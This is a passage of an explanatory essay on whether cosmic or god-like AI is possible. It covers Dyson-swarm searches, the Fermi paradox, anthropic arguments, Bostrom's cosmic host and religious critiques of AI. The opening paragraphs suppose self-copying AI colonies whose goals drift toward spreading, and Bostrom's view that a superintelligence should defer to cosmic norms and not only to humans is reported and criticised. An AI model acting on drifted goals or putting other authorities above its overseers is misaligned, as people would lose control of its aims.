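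The theorem about harmless programs also applies to the AI. An exact copy might not need checking, but if a colony rewrote itself to become more intelligent, no general procedure could establish that every possible new version would serve the old goal. The AI could allow only changes it could prove safe, as Melo and colleagues recommend for human engineers, but a colony that accepted this restriction might fall behind one that didn't. Colonies that came to care more about spreading than about their original purpose could also leave more descendants than the rest.

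An AI could try to prevent drift by fixing the exact meaning of its goal before the probes left. This would work best for goals that need little interpretation, such as calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but most people would not want an AI to have goals like that. Fixing the meaning of a goal like helping people to live well would be much harder, because nobody could settle in advance every question about what counts as a person or a good life. Every colony would also repeat any mistake in the original definition.

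Under Bostrom's broad definition, colonies that kept the same values could still form a singleton even if no one gave orders, because he counts shared values and those who hold them as a single agency. But he says that singletons too far apart to affect one another would be separate. Once cosmic expansion cut off the most distant colonies, they could keep pursuing the same goals, but none could find out whether the others still did.

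## What the empty sky and our own existence suggest

If an AI on the scale of stars or galaxies is possible, humans are unlikely to be the first with the chance to build one. The Milky Way is more than twice as old as the Earth, so another civilisation could have started billions of years before ours. Yet astronomers have found no sign of one. This puzzle is now called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked colleagues in 1950 where everybody was.

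### Why somebody should be here already

The astrophysicist Michael Hart published the best-known version of the argument in 1975. Tipler, who later proposed the Omega Point, strengthened it in 1980. Together their reasoning goes like this:

1. If intelligent life is common, many civilisations in the Milky Way are far older than ours.
2. Some of them can travel between stars, or build machines that can.
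3. At least one of these would spread from star to star and keep going.
4. Filling the galaxy takes much less time than the oldest civilisations have had.
5. So somebody would have reached our solar system by now.
6. Nobody has.
7. So intelligent life is not common.

The fourth step is the easiest to check. Hart assumed ships that travel at a tenth of the speed of light. They would cross most of the galaxy in about 650,000 years, or twice that if the colonists stopped between journeys for as long as each journey took. Tipler imagined probes that copy themselves on arrival, and estimated that even with slow rockets the probes could explore the whole galaxy in under 300 million years, about 2 per cent of the galaxy's age.

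Tipler's probes also make the second and third steps more plausible, because nobody has to emigrate and one working probe is enough to start. Their weak point is that they must copy themselves, as the machines in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan must. The sixth step is less certain than it sounds, since we could easily have missed a small dead probe in the asteroid belt.

A cosmic AI would be much easier to detect. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III* (Griffith, Wright and colleagues, 2015) points out that if Hart is right about how fast settlement spreads, a galaxy spends very little time partly settled. Most galaxies should therefore be either empty or full, and astronomers can look for the full ones.

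### Looking for waste heat

Dyson pointed out that a civilisation that runs on starlight must give off waste heat. Machines at about room temperature would glow in the mid-infrared, at wavelengths around 20 times longer than those of visible light. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would look too dim in visible light and too bright in the infrared.

Griffith and colleagues looked for such galaxies with WISE, a NASA space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. They covered about 100,000 galaxies, a thousand times as many as the only earlier search. None turns more than 85 per cent of its starlight into mid-infrared radiation, and only 50 are bright enough to be turning more than half. Those 50 include Arp 220, where dust heated by newborn stars produces the infrared glow. So at most one galaxy in 2,000 has a civilisation that uses most of the galaxy's starlight, and quite possibly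 none does. The search would not have detected a civilisation that used a tenth of the starlight.

Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, looked for waste heat from technology in 19,617 nearby galaxies. They set an upper limit for each galaxy by treating all of its mid-infrared light as possible waste heat. The typical limit was about 2 per cent of the Milky Way's starlight. They concluded with 95 per cent confidence that at most one nearby galaxy in about 6,200 gives off room-temperature waste heat equal to a fifth or more of the Milky Way's starlight.

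That conclusion is stronger than the method allows. The calculation counts only galaxies whose maximum waste heat is below the threshold, so it would leave out any galaxy that really had that much. About 1,000 galaxies in the sample are above the threshold, and the method can't tell whether their heat comes from dust or machines. Huang and colleagues also excluded galaxies whose colours suggested a burst of star formation or a black hole swallowing gas, and they acknowledge that a galactic civilisation might have the same colours.

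In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) criticised both how Huang and colleagues treated dust and how they left out galaxies. Curtis and colleagues studied only 129 galaxies, but modelled each one's stars, gas, dust and central black hole using its brightness at 24 wavelengths. They tested the method by adding simulated swarms to the data and trying to recover them. They could detect swarms that caught as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight in old, quiet galaxies, but in dusty galaxies with many young stars the swarms had to catch about 20 per cent.

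Adding a swarm to the model did not improve the fit for any of the 129 galaxies. For quiet galaxies without a dominant central black hole, the typical upper limit on the share of starlight a swarm could be catching was 0.3 per cent. Because the sample is so small, Curtis and colleagues can say only that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies like these have swarms that catch a quarter of their light, and fewer than 14.6 per cent have swarms that catch a twentieth. They hope to extend the search to about 10 million galaxies.

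They also suggest an easy way to check any future candidate. Dust that produces a lot of infrared light also reddens the light of glowing gas, because it absorbs blue light more than red, while a swarm dims all colours equally. A galaxy with a large infrared excess and little reddening would therefore be hard to explain with dust.

These limits apply to swarms warmer than about 100 kelvin, but a civilisation that wanted to compute efficiently might keep its swarm nearly as cold as empty space, like the outermost shell of a Matrioshka brain. Curtis and colleagues describe a 2016 search by the astronomer Brian Lacki, which checked about three million galaxies and found none enclosed at such temperatures, though it would have missed a galaxy that was only partly enclosed. Radio searches have also found nothing. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) concludes that at most one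 in a million moderately large galaxies has a transmitter with power comparable to a whole galaxy's output. This is weaker evidence about cosmic AI, which might have no reason to broadcast.

### Seven stars with too much infrared

Astronomers have also searched for single Dyson swarms in the Milky Way. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) examined about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light years and found seven with unexplained infrared light. All seven were red dwarfs, which are smaller and cooler than the Sun. The infrared matched what a swarm at 100 to 300 kelvin would give off if it absorbed roughly a tenth of its star's light.

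A more ordinary possibility was that a dusty galaxy happened to lie behind each star. WISE's images are blurry at the relevant wavelengths, so a star and a galaxy could easily have appeared as one source. Radio astronomers soon found radio sources close to three of the stars, and in 2025 sharper observations showed that the one near star G was a distant galaxy with an active black hole.

The James Webb Space Telescope then looked at two stars with no radio source nearby. A swarm that warm would have to be no farther from its star than about the Earth's distance from the Sun, so Webb would see the two as a single point. *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026), the fourth paper in the series, reports that Webb instead found a separate galaxy about one arcsecond (a 3,600th of a degree) from each star. At the longest wavelength photographed, star D supplied only about 2 per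 cent of the light.

In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) checked the others against older images and radio surveys. The table combines the results.

| Star | Likely source of the extra infrared |
|---|---|
| A | Probably a galaxy, since a radio source lies almost exactly behind the star |
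| B | Very likely a galaxy, since the infrared comes from a radio source 3 arcseconds away |
| C | Very likely a galaxy, since the infrared comes from a faint object 3.6 arcseconds away |
| D | A galaxy, seen by Webb |
| E | A galaxy, seen by Webb |
| F | Unclear |
| G | A galaxy with an active black hole |

Astronomers have since added three more candidates, whose infrared emission is also unexplained so far. That should not raise hopes much, because star D turned out to have a background galaxy even though, before the Webb results, the evidence for one was among the weakest for any candidate.

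Suazo and colleagues thought background galaxies could explain only a minority of the seven. They estimated that about one star in 80,000 appears so close to a suitable galaxy that WISE can't separate the two, and applied this rate to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. But a star could be among the 200,000 because a galaxy behind it had made it look brighter. Applied to all five million stars, the same rate gives about 60. Zackrisson and colleagues think 60 is too high, since other checks would have caught many of these galaxies. Still, a search through millions of stars will find some very unlikely coincidences that look like discoveries.

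### Is cosmic AI impossible, or does nobody want it?

The simplest explanation for the empty sky is that nobody can build a cosmic AI. Self-copying factories might never work well enough, or civilisations might always collapse first. How strongly the searches support this explanation depends on how many civilisations we expected to find.

Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that cosmic AI is achievable and, independently, a 50 per cent chance that another civilisation exists close enough for us to see its work. Suppose too that if both are true, we would certainly have seen that work. Seeing nothing should then lower your probability that cosmic AI is achievable from 50 to 33 per cent. If you had put the chance of such a civilisation at only 10 per cent, your probability should fall only to 47 per cent.

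Or perhaps civilisations could build cosmic AI but choose not to. They would all have to make the same choice, however. If each has a 99 per cent chance of staying at home, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten of them all do, but only about one chance in 23,000 that a thousand all do. So the explanation works well only if there are few civilisations, or if they share a strong reason to stay at home. For example, reversible computers might give them all the thinking they want without a star's worth of energy.

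Even if civilisations' own AI destroys them, as some people suggest, that doesn't by itself explain the silence. An AI capable of destroying its makers might also be capable of building a Dyson swarm, and we would see its swarm as easily as theirs.

The empty sky is much better evidence about cosmic AI than about god-like AI. A god-like AI might fit into a single building, and our telescopes couldn't detect a building around another star.

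### Life may be rare

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that we should never have been confident of finding other civilisations. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying several factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. They use a single best guess for each factor, even though some are almost completely unknown.

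An example in their paper shows why this is a mistake. Suppose the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, and we know only that each lies between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine guesses gives one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of there being none would be negligible.

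But suppose we instead pick a random value between 0 and 0.2 for each factor, multiply them, and repeat this many times. The average is still 100 civilisations, but about 21 per cent of the simulated galaxies are empty. A few galaxies with an enormous number of civilisations keep the average high. So an average of 100 gives no reason to be surprised by an empty galaxy.

The real uncertainties are much wider. Nobody knows whether life begins on most suitable planets or on almost none, and estimates differ by many factors of ten. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord used ranges based on the scientific literature and accounted for the lack of any sign of other civilisations. They found a 53 to 99.6 per cent chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 39 to 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

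The numbers depend on how wide the ranges are, and people can reasonably disagree about that. The calculation provides no new evidence that life is rare. But it shows that the silence isn't very surprising given how little we know, so we don't need an exotic explanation for it. If this is right, the absence of cosmic AI is little evidence of whether anyone could build one.

### They may be on their way

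In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), Robin Hanson and three colleagues start from a different puzzle, which is why we are here when the universe is only 14 billion years old and many stars will shine for trillions of years. If life has to pass six very unlikely steps to become intelligent, the chance of passing all six grows with the sixth power of the time available. A planet that lasts ten times as long would then be a million times as likely to produce intelligent life, so most civilisations should appear long after ours.

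Hanson and colleagues suggest that some civilisations expand very fast and transform the space they take over, so no new civilisation can arise there. A new civilisation therefore has to arise early, before the space runs out. They estimate that expanding civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that we could meet one in 200 million to two billion years.

We don't see expanding civilisations because they travel almost as fast as the light that would reveal them. If a civilisation a billion light years away starts expanding at 90 per cent of the speed of light, the first light from its expansion reaches us after a billion years, and its ships arrive only 110 million years later. Most observers would therefore live before that light arrived and see an empty sky. At half the speed of light, the ships would arrive a billion years after the light, and the empty sky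 would be harder to explain.

If Hanson and colleagues are right, cosmic AI is possible and somebody has probably built it. But they infer that such civilisations expand fast partly because we don't see any, so the empty sky can't also confirm their theory. They also have to assume that we appeared at a typical time for a civilisation like ours, and treating ourselves as typical is controversial.

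### They may be waiting for the cold

Sandberg, Armstrong and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that old civilisations are asleep. Erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilisation that cared mainly about computing could do more of it by storing its energy and waiting. The radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 kelvin. If dark energy is constant, the temperature of space will eventually reach a minimum of about 10^-30 kelvin, at which the same energy could erase about 10^30 times as many bits.

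Bennett, who helped to explain Landauer's limit, answered them in 2019 with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. They argued that the proposal assumes a computer can get rid of unwanted information only by heating the background of space. But a computer with a supply of blank memory can instead swap each unwanted bit for a blank one. This uses one blank bit per unwanted bit at any temperature, so waiting gains nothing. Today's universe is full of physical systems far from their maximum disorder that could serve the same purpose as blank memory, and a civilisation could start using them now.

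The reply removes the main reason to wait. Even if there were another reason, sleeping civilisations might still be visible. Stars are burning fuel that a patient civilisation would want to save, and cosmic expansion is carrying other galaxies out of its reach, so it would have a strong motive to do some large-scale engineering before going to sleep.

### Should we expect to be superintelligent?

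We can also look for evidence in the fact that we are human. The philosopher John Leslie imagined an experiment in which three people receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 do in a later one. If you have an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later century, because if everyone makes that bet, 5,000 people win and three lose. Bostrom turned this kind of reasoning into a rule called the self-sampling assumption. Under this rule, you should reason as if you were a random member of your "reference class", the group of observers you could have turned out to be.

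Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to machines. By superintelligence he means Chalmers's AI++, which is as far above us as we are above mice. In outline, he argues:

1. If people create one superintelligence, there will probably be many, or one that keeps growing.
2. Most of the conscious experience in the world will then belong to superintelligent minds.
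3. We should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, so most experience probably doesn't belong to superintelligent minds.
4. So we will probably never create a superintelligence.

The effect can be very large. Suppose you think superintelligence is as likely as not to arrive. Suppose also that human experience would make up a thousandth of all experience if it arrived, and all of it if it didn't. Finding that you are human should then lower your probability of superintelligence from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, even though you have learned nothing about computers.

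Pereira notes that the argument doesn't show what would stop us, and that it applies to the whole universe as well as to the Earth. His best defence is that we rely on similar reasoning elsewhere. Some physical theories imply that, over infinite time, random collisions of particles will produce far more brains than evolution did. Most of those brains would have chaotic experiences, and he thinks our orderly experiences are good evidence that we aren't among them. He argues that we lose that evidence if we refuse to treat ourselves as a sample of anything.

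The usual objection is that the answer depends on the choice of reference class. Pereira uses all conscious beings at all times. But if the class contains only beings who don't know whether superintelligence will ever exist, it would exclude superintelligent minds, since they would presumably know. Humans would then be typical whether or not superintelligence arrived, and being human would be no evidence either way. There is no generally accepted rule for choosing the class.

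Animals greatly outnumber people, so if we were random conscious beings, as Pereira assumes, we should expect to be mice or fish. He therefore weights each moment of experience by how much consciousness it contains, so that one human counts for more than one mouse. Nobody can yet measure whether this weighting is enough to offset the number of animals. Because he introduces the weights to make humans typical, it is also hard to accept human typicality as independent evidence about machines.

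Leslie's emerald thought experiment supports Pereira's argument less than it seems to, because in the experiment you know that both groups will exist and are uncertain only about which one you are in. We already know that we are human, and our uncertainty is about whether the other group will ever exist. One of the first 10,000 humans could have used Pereira's reasoning to conclude, wrongly, that there would probably never be billions of people.

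A rival rule, the self-indication assumption, cancels the argument by counting your existence as evidence for theories with more observers. In the example above, superintelligence makes the total amount of experience a thousand times greater, which exactly offsets the thousandfold penalty for being human and returns the probability to 50 per cent. But the rule also implies, strangely, that we should be almost certain of any theory with a trillion times as many observers as its rival before doing any experiment.

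Even if Pereira is right about everything else, his argument applies only to conscious machines. He is unconvinced by the objection that computers can't be conscious. But a machine could have god-like abilities in the comparative sense without being conscious, and his argument gives no reason to think such machines are unlikely.

### Bostrom's cosmic host

Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft written as a list of points, suggests that much more powerful beings probably exist already. By a "cosmic host" he means a being or set of beings whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, including any universes beyond our own. He gives several reasons to think there is one:

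- We may be living in a simulation, in which case somebody is running it.
- The universe may be infinite, or so large that advanced civilisations almost certainly exist somewhere in it.
- There may be many universes, as some theories in physics imply.
- There may be a god or gods.
- Humans may create superintelligences that become a cosmic host later.

The empty sky hardly affects these reasons, because most of Bostrom's candidates are outside the observable universe. He already thinks it arguably unlikely that there are other civilisations within it. Some candidates might also exceed the limits of our physics, since a simulator could live in a universe with different laws.

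Pereira's argument is harder to reconcile with the cosmic host. If the cosmos is full of conscious superintelligent minds, humans are extremely untypical, and he thinks we should not expect to be. Bostrom mentions that the self-indication assumption would make a host more likely, but notes that other theories reject it. Whether our existence counts for or against a cosmos full of superior minds therefore depends on which disputed rule one accepts.

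Bostrom then suggests that the host may have norms, much as countries do, and that we have both prudential and moral reasons to respect them. The prudential reason is that the host might affect things we care about. It could do this even if no signal can travel between its location and ours, by predicting how we would act and adjusting its behaviour accordingly. Morally, our position is like that of a guest, who should follow the rules of the house, or a strong passenger on a sleeper train, who should not force a window shut when everyone else wants it open.

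Bostrom draws two main conclusions for people who build AI. They should try to make any superintelligence a "good cosmic citizen", modest and cooperative towards whatever other powers exist, rather than one that serves only humans. They should also consider that the host may want superintelligence to exist here. If so, it would dislike delays that make it much more likely that we never build one. Bostrom worries less about a leading developer pausing for six months to check its safety measures, because competitors will eventually catch up. He worries more about a worldwide six-month ban, because the movement behind it might grow and make the ban permanent.

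He adds many qualifications. The host might not want a quarrelsome superintelligence at all, and might prefer us to solve the alignment problem first if doing so didn't put the whole project at risk. He finds it unclear whether building superintelligence sooner would make it better or worse behaved. He also says that the draft doesn't try to weigh everything relevant. *Nick Bostrom on superintelligent AI and the cosmic host* (2024), a sympathetic commentary in Mindplex, still reads him as warming to the idea of building superintelligence quickly, and says the caveats leave him "plausible deniability".

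The most serious problem is that Bostrom's reasons for believing in a host support very different hosts. Together they may make it probable that some host exists, but advising AI builders requires knowing what that host wants. A simulator studying how civilisations fail, a god who values humility and a distant society of machines might want opposite things from us. As with Pascal's mugger, for every being that would reward us for building superintelligence quickly, we can imagine another that would reward us for waiting. Bostrom hopes that most hosts would at least value cooperation. That is plausible for hosts that have to live with one another, but we have less reason to expect it of a simulator with no equals.

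Including our own future creations also makes the conclusion easier to reach but less useful. If the only host is a superintelligence that humans have yet to build, its norms will depend on what its builders do, so the builders can't use those norms as a guide.

The moral comparisons also differ from the host's case. The passengers on the train have told us what they want, and the owner of the house has a right to decide what happens there, but the host has told us nothing, and Bostrom defines it by its power rather than by any right to rule. Another reason he gives for deferring to the host is that beings so much wiser than us would probably know more about morality. That might justify listening to them if they ever spoke, but until then anyone who tries to follow the host's wishes is relying on a human guess about what they are.

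## Religious roots and past predictions

Bostrom's cosmic host sounds a lot like God, and some critics think such resemblances discredit the whole subject. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan called the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence is supposed to surpass ours, "a religious rather than a scientific vision". Other critics point out that people have been predicting thinking machines for 60 years and getting the dates wrong. Both complaints are about the people who hold these beliefs, so it isn't obvious what we can learn from them about machines.

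### Salvation by computer

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, makes the most detailed case for religious roots. His *Apocalyptic AI* (2008) named three features of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and hope for purified bodies in which to live there. He found all three in popular books by Moravec and Kurzweil. He developed the comparison in a book, also called *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), and in an article, *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), which the table follows.

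| | Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | Evil forces make good people suffer | Our bodies make us learn slowly, forget and die |
| What will end it | God will soon defeat evil | Technology will soon free us from the body |
| Why it is certain | God has planned it | Evolution and exponential growth lead there |
| The new world | A kingdom free of evil | Cyberspace, and in the end a universe turned into a thinking computer |
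| Our new form | Glorified, angelic bodies | Minds copied into machines |
| The dead | They rise again | Computers simulate them |

Almost all of these writers reject the God of Judaism and Christianity, and they disagree on some details. Kevin Warwick, for instance, expects people to add computers to their brains but keep their bodies. Teilhard and Tipler fit the pattern even better because they kept both God and the ending. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the same dream in more recent promises that technology will fix a broken world, extend life and free the mind from the body.

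Parallels this general are easy to find, though. In 1806 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, that future nations would know of smallpox only from history. His letter has an affliction, a deliverer and a promised age free of the disease. His prediction also came true, with the last natural case occurring in 1977.

Geraci's comparison with Japan is better evidence. If the vision came only from facts about computers, it should look much the same wherever engineers build robots. But the Japanese examples don't involve escaping from the body. Shinto, the traditional religion of Japan, finds sacred power in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, and priests often held ceremonies when the first industrial robots arrived in factories. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood.

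People's religious surroundings seem to affect the hopes they attach to robots. The effect on their forecasts is less clear, because someone can have a robot blessed and also expect superintelligence. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese company SoftBank, told shareholders in 2024 that he was born to bring about artificial superintelligence.

### Blessings and churches

People also use religious language about much simpler programs. In *Blessed by the algorithm*, Singler (2020), an anthropologist now at the University of Zurich, examined 181 tweets from 2014 to 2019 that contained the title phrase and sorted them into seven types. Some came from people whose videos had suddenly become popular, and others from listeners who liked a playlist. The most popular tweet quoted a driver for the ride-hailing company Lyft who was having a great day. By her count, only 26 of the tweets, about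 one in seven, had specifically religious content beyond the phrase itself. She found only seven tweets by or about people "cursed by the algorithm".

Many of these people were joking, and Singler doesn't claim that they worshipped anything, but she argues that jokes and metaphors can still influence what people believe and help new religious movements seem legitimate. The tweets also show that a program needs little intelligence to attract this kind of talk. Lyft's program matches cars with passengers. Drivers may talk about its favour because it affects their income and they can't see how it works, much as farmers once talked about the rain. Musk's prediction that superintelligence will seem godlike to some people would therefore be easy to fulfil.

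A few people speak of an AI god literally. The best-known case is Way of the Future, a church that Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, registered in California in 2015. The University of Chicago Divinity School quotes its stated aim, to "develop and promote the realization of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". Epstein's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that Levandowski also filed to register it as a church with the American tax authorities. Business Insider's *Ex-Google executive Anthony Levandowski is founding a church* reports that he planned a gospel called "The Manual" and public worship. The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* describes the church's purpose as a peaceful transfer of power from humans to machines.

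Levandowski closed the church in 2021 and gave its money, about $170,000, to a civil-rights fund. Two years later he revived it, with a reported following of a "couple thousand", according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023).

Speaking to *Wired* in 2017, Levandowski asked what else we should call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. He said he didn't mean a god who makes lightning or hurricanes. He was using the comparative sense of "god-like", and Hogarth chose the word for a similar reason. But greater intelligence alone doesn't make something worth worshipping, or we would worship the cleverest people we know. The church's existence also isn't evidence about whether anyone can build such a machine, because people could worship one that is never built.

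### Idols, eugenics and endless growth

The Catholic Church objects to this kind of worship however capable the machine is. *Antiqua et Nova* (Vatican, 2025), a note that Pope Francis approved, calls it idolatry to put a human creation in God's place. It warns that AI may be more seductive than the idols of the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak. It also says that people who worship AI are really worshipping humanity, and so become slaves to their own work.

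That argument would still hold for a machine that was god-like in the comparative sense, because people would still have made it. The note's remarks about what AI can do are weaker. It calls AI "a pale reflection of humanity", partly because AI learns from material people have produced. But students learn from their teachers and sometimes surpass them. A footnote adds that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent would remain merely "functional". Nothing a machine did could count against this claim, so it doesn't help us predict what machines will do.

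Francis's successor, Leo XIV, devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to the subject in May 2026. According to Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026), he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, a dazzling achievement that concentrates power, weakens truth and turns people into data points. These dangers could arise even if nobody worshipped AI.

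In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI have a different source, Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism (DAIR, *TESCREAL*), overlapping movements that mostly hope to use technology or careful reasoning to improve humanity's long-term future. One link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society.

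Gebru and Torres say that the eugenicists' prejudices, including racism and ableism, are still widespread in the movement to build AGI and lead to systems that harm marginalised groups. If true, this is a serious charge against the people and companies responsible, but it isn't evidence that AGI is impossible. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the concept of correlation, which doctors use to study heart disease without sharing his views. The history is a good reason to check how today's AI systems treat people, but the results of those checks matter more.

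Gebru and Torres's practical advice doesn't depend on the history either. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety procedures. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their paper, Jaiswal (2025) also highlights their objection to systems with "undefined" applications. It is hard to test whether a machine is safe if nobody has said what it is for. But Gebru and Torres also describe AGI as "presumably all-knowing", which no ordinary definition of AGI requires. This treats AGI as "god-like" in the absolute sense, a mistake critics can make as easily as enthusiasts.

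Adam Becker, a science writer who trained as an astrophysicist, combines both kinds of criticism in his book *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that Silicon Valley's dreams of superintelligence and space colonies offer a technological salvation, including an escape from death, and that they conveniently make endless business growth look like a moral duty. He also argues that some of the plans won't work, for instance because Mars has toxic soil and dangerous radiation. The second kind of argument is more damaging because it holds whatever people's motives are.

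### When the origin of a belief matters

Rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is known as the genetic fallacy. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a "primeval atom". The astronomer Fred Hoyle, who preferred a universe with no beginning, thought that ideas like this owed too much to Genesis. Lemaître insisted that he kept his physics and his religion apart, but the idea could be tested whether or not he did. In 1965 radio astronomers reported the faint radiation that a hot early universe should have left behind.

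A more careful critic can use a debunking argument, which tries to show that people would hold a belief whether or not it were true. If it succeeds, the fact that people hold the belief is no evidence for it. The argument doesn't try to show that the belief is false.

For example, suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance of a singularity by 2045, and then an expert predicts one. If experts make this prediction 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false, your probability should rise to 80 per cent. Then you learn that this expert longs to see his dead father again and would have predicted a singularity whether or not one was coming. (Kurzweil has kept boxes of his father's papers in the hope that an AI could one day recreate him.) The prediction is no longer evidence, so your probability should return to 50 per cent. It shouldn't fall any lower,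 because a hope he would have had either way isn't evidence against a singularity.

The critic also has to show that the believer would have ignored contrary evidence, and a motive doesn't prove that. Geraci doesn't attempt this. He thinks the hidden theology matters because it influences public debate and funding, "regardless of whether those theologies make accurate predictions". Singler comes closer to a debunking argument. Randall Reed, a scholar of religion, says that a superintelligence might actually have god-like power, and she replies that he overlooks how far such scenarios are products of apocalyptic cultures. They may well be, but Reed's claim was about what a machine could do, and her reply doesn't settle that.

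Debunking works best against claims that rest mainly on somebody's word. The ten-stage list dates god-like AI to the 23rd or 24th century without giving any reasoning, so if its authors would have expected god-like AI whatever the evidence, nothing supports the date. The same goes for a writer's confidence that the whole process is inevitable. Promises of salvation are especially vulnerable because no measurement shows that a copy of your mind would be you, or that life in cyberspace would be good.

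But debunking doesn't affect Landauer's limit, which follows from thermodynamics and applies to every computer regardless of its builders' hopes. It doesn't affect measured trends either, since sceptics and believers can both count the transistors on a chip. It can weaken a forecast that a trend will continue for another century, because someone had to decide to extend the trend that far.

A longing for heaven doesn't easily explain Yudkowsky's belief that a machine will kill everyone. In 2000 he co-founded an institute to bring about superintelligence, and within eight months he had started to worry that a highly intelligent machine might not be good. He eventually stopped expecting superintelligence to bring salvation but still expected it to be overwhelmingly powerful. In ThePrint's extract from a later book, Geraci uses "eschatological" for stories that stop at the end of the world and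 "apocalyptic" for those that go on to a better one, so by his definition Yudkowsky's warning isn't apocalyptic.

He might have other motives, such as wanting to feel important. But a sceptic who would find it humiliating to be outdone by a machine also has a motive for denying that it could happen, and we should discount their opinion in the same way.

### Dates that have come and gone

Forecasts with dates are easier to judge than motives. Good, who first argued for an intelligence explosion, also predicted a date for the machine that would start it. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the word "singularity", predicted a range of dates.

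| Forecast | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, 1965: within 20 years, machines will be able to do any work a man can do | They could not in 1985 |
| Good, 1965: somebody will probably build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century | Nobody did |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence will arrive between 2005 and 2030 | Four years remain |
| Piet Hut, 1997: a computer may need a hundred years or more to beat people at Go | AlphaGo beat a leading professional in 2016 |
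| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029 and a singularity by 2045 | Still open |

Hut, an astrophysicist, was a sceptic, and his prediction was wrong by at least 80 years. The record therefore shows that people are bad at predicting when AI advances will happen, not simply that they expect too much from AI.

A single miss also doesn't refute a forecast like Good's, because he said only that the machine was more likely than not to be built. Suppose someone in 2004 had given Vinge's range, 2005 to 2030, a 90 per cent chance of being right, spread evenly over its 26 years, and had given "later or never" the other 10 per cent. After 22 years without success, the last four years have about 14 per cent of the original probability, compared with 10 per cent for "later or never". The forecaster should now be about 58 per cent confident in the range, down from 90. In practice, we would also take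 account of how fast AI has improved recently.

Kurzweil has made enough predictions to calculate a success rate, but the result depends on who judges them. In 2010 he judged that 86 per cent of his 1999 predictions for 2009 were correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by Stuart Armstrong put the figure at less than half. They later judged more than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 to be clearly false.

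Armstrong and his colleague Kaj Sotala also tested whether forecasters are hoping to be saved, in which case their predicted dates should tend to fall just before they expect to die. In 2012 they examined 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI and found no sign of this. But more than a third of the forecasters expected it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, whenever they were writing. Forecasts that are always about 20 years away are of little use for judging when human-level AI will arrive, even if hope didn't influence them.

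Current forecasts differ by decades. Nobody has shown that any system far exceeds humans in virtually every field, and people disagree about whether AGI exists. Amodei thinks AI might be more capable than everyone within one or two years. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was October 2032 for the first general AI system. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median date of 2050 from its experts and 2047 from people with strong forecasting records, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Under its demanding definition, the AI must beat nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job. The institute says recent test results suggest that its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

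If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will deserve more trust about the 2030s, but not much more about his prediction that the universe will wake up. Someone who extended the trend in aircraft speeds in 1930 could have correctly predicted supersonic flight, but extending it far enough would also have led them to predict aircraft faster than light. Heat and cost stopped the trend, and the official speed record for a crewed jet aircraft, about 3,530 kilometres an hour, dates from 1976. Forecasters could not have learned of these limits from their success in predicting the speeds of slower planes.

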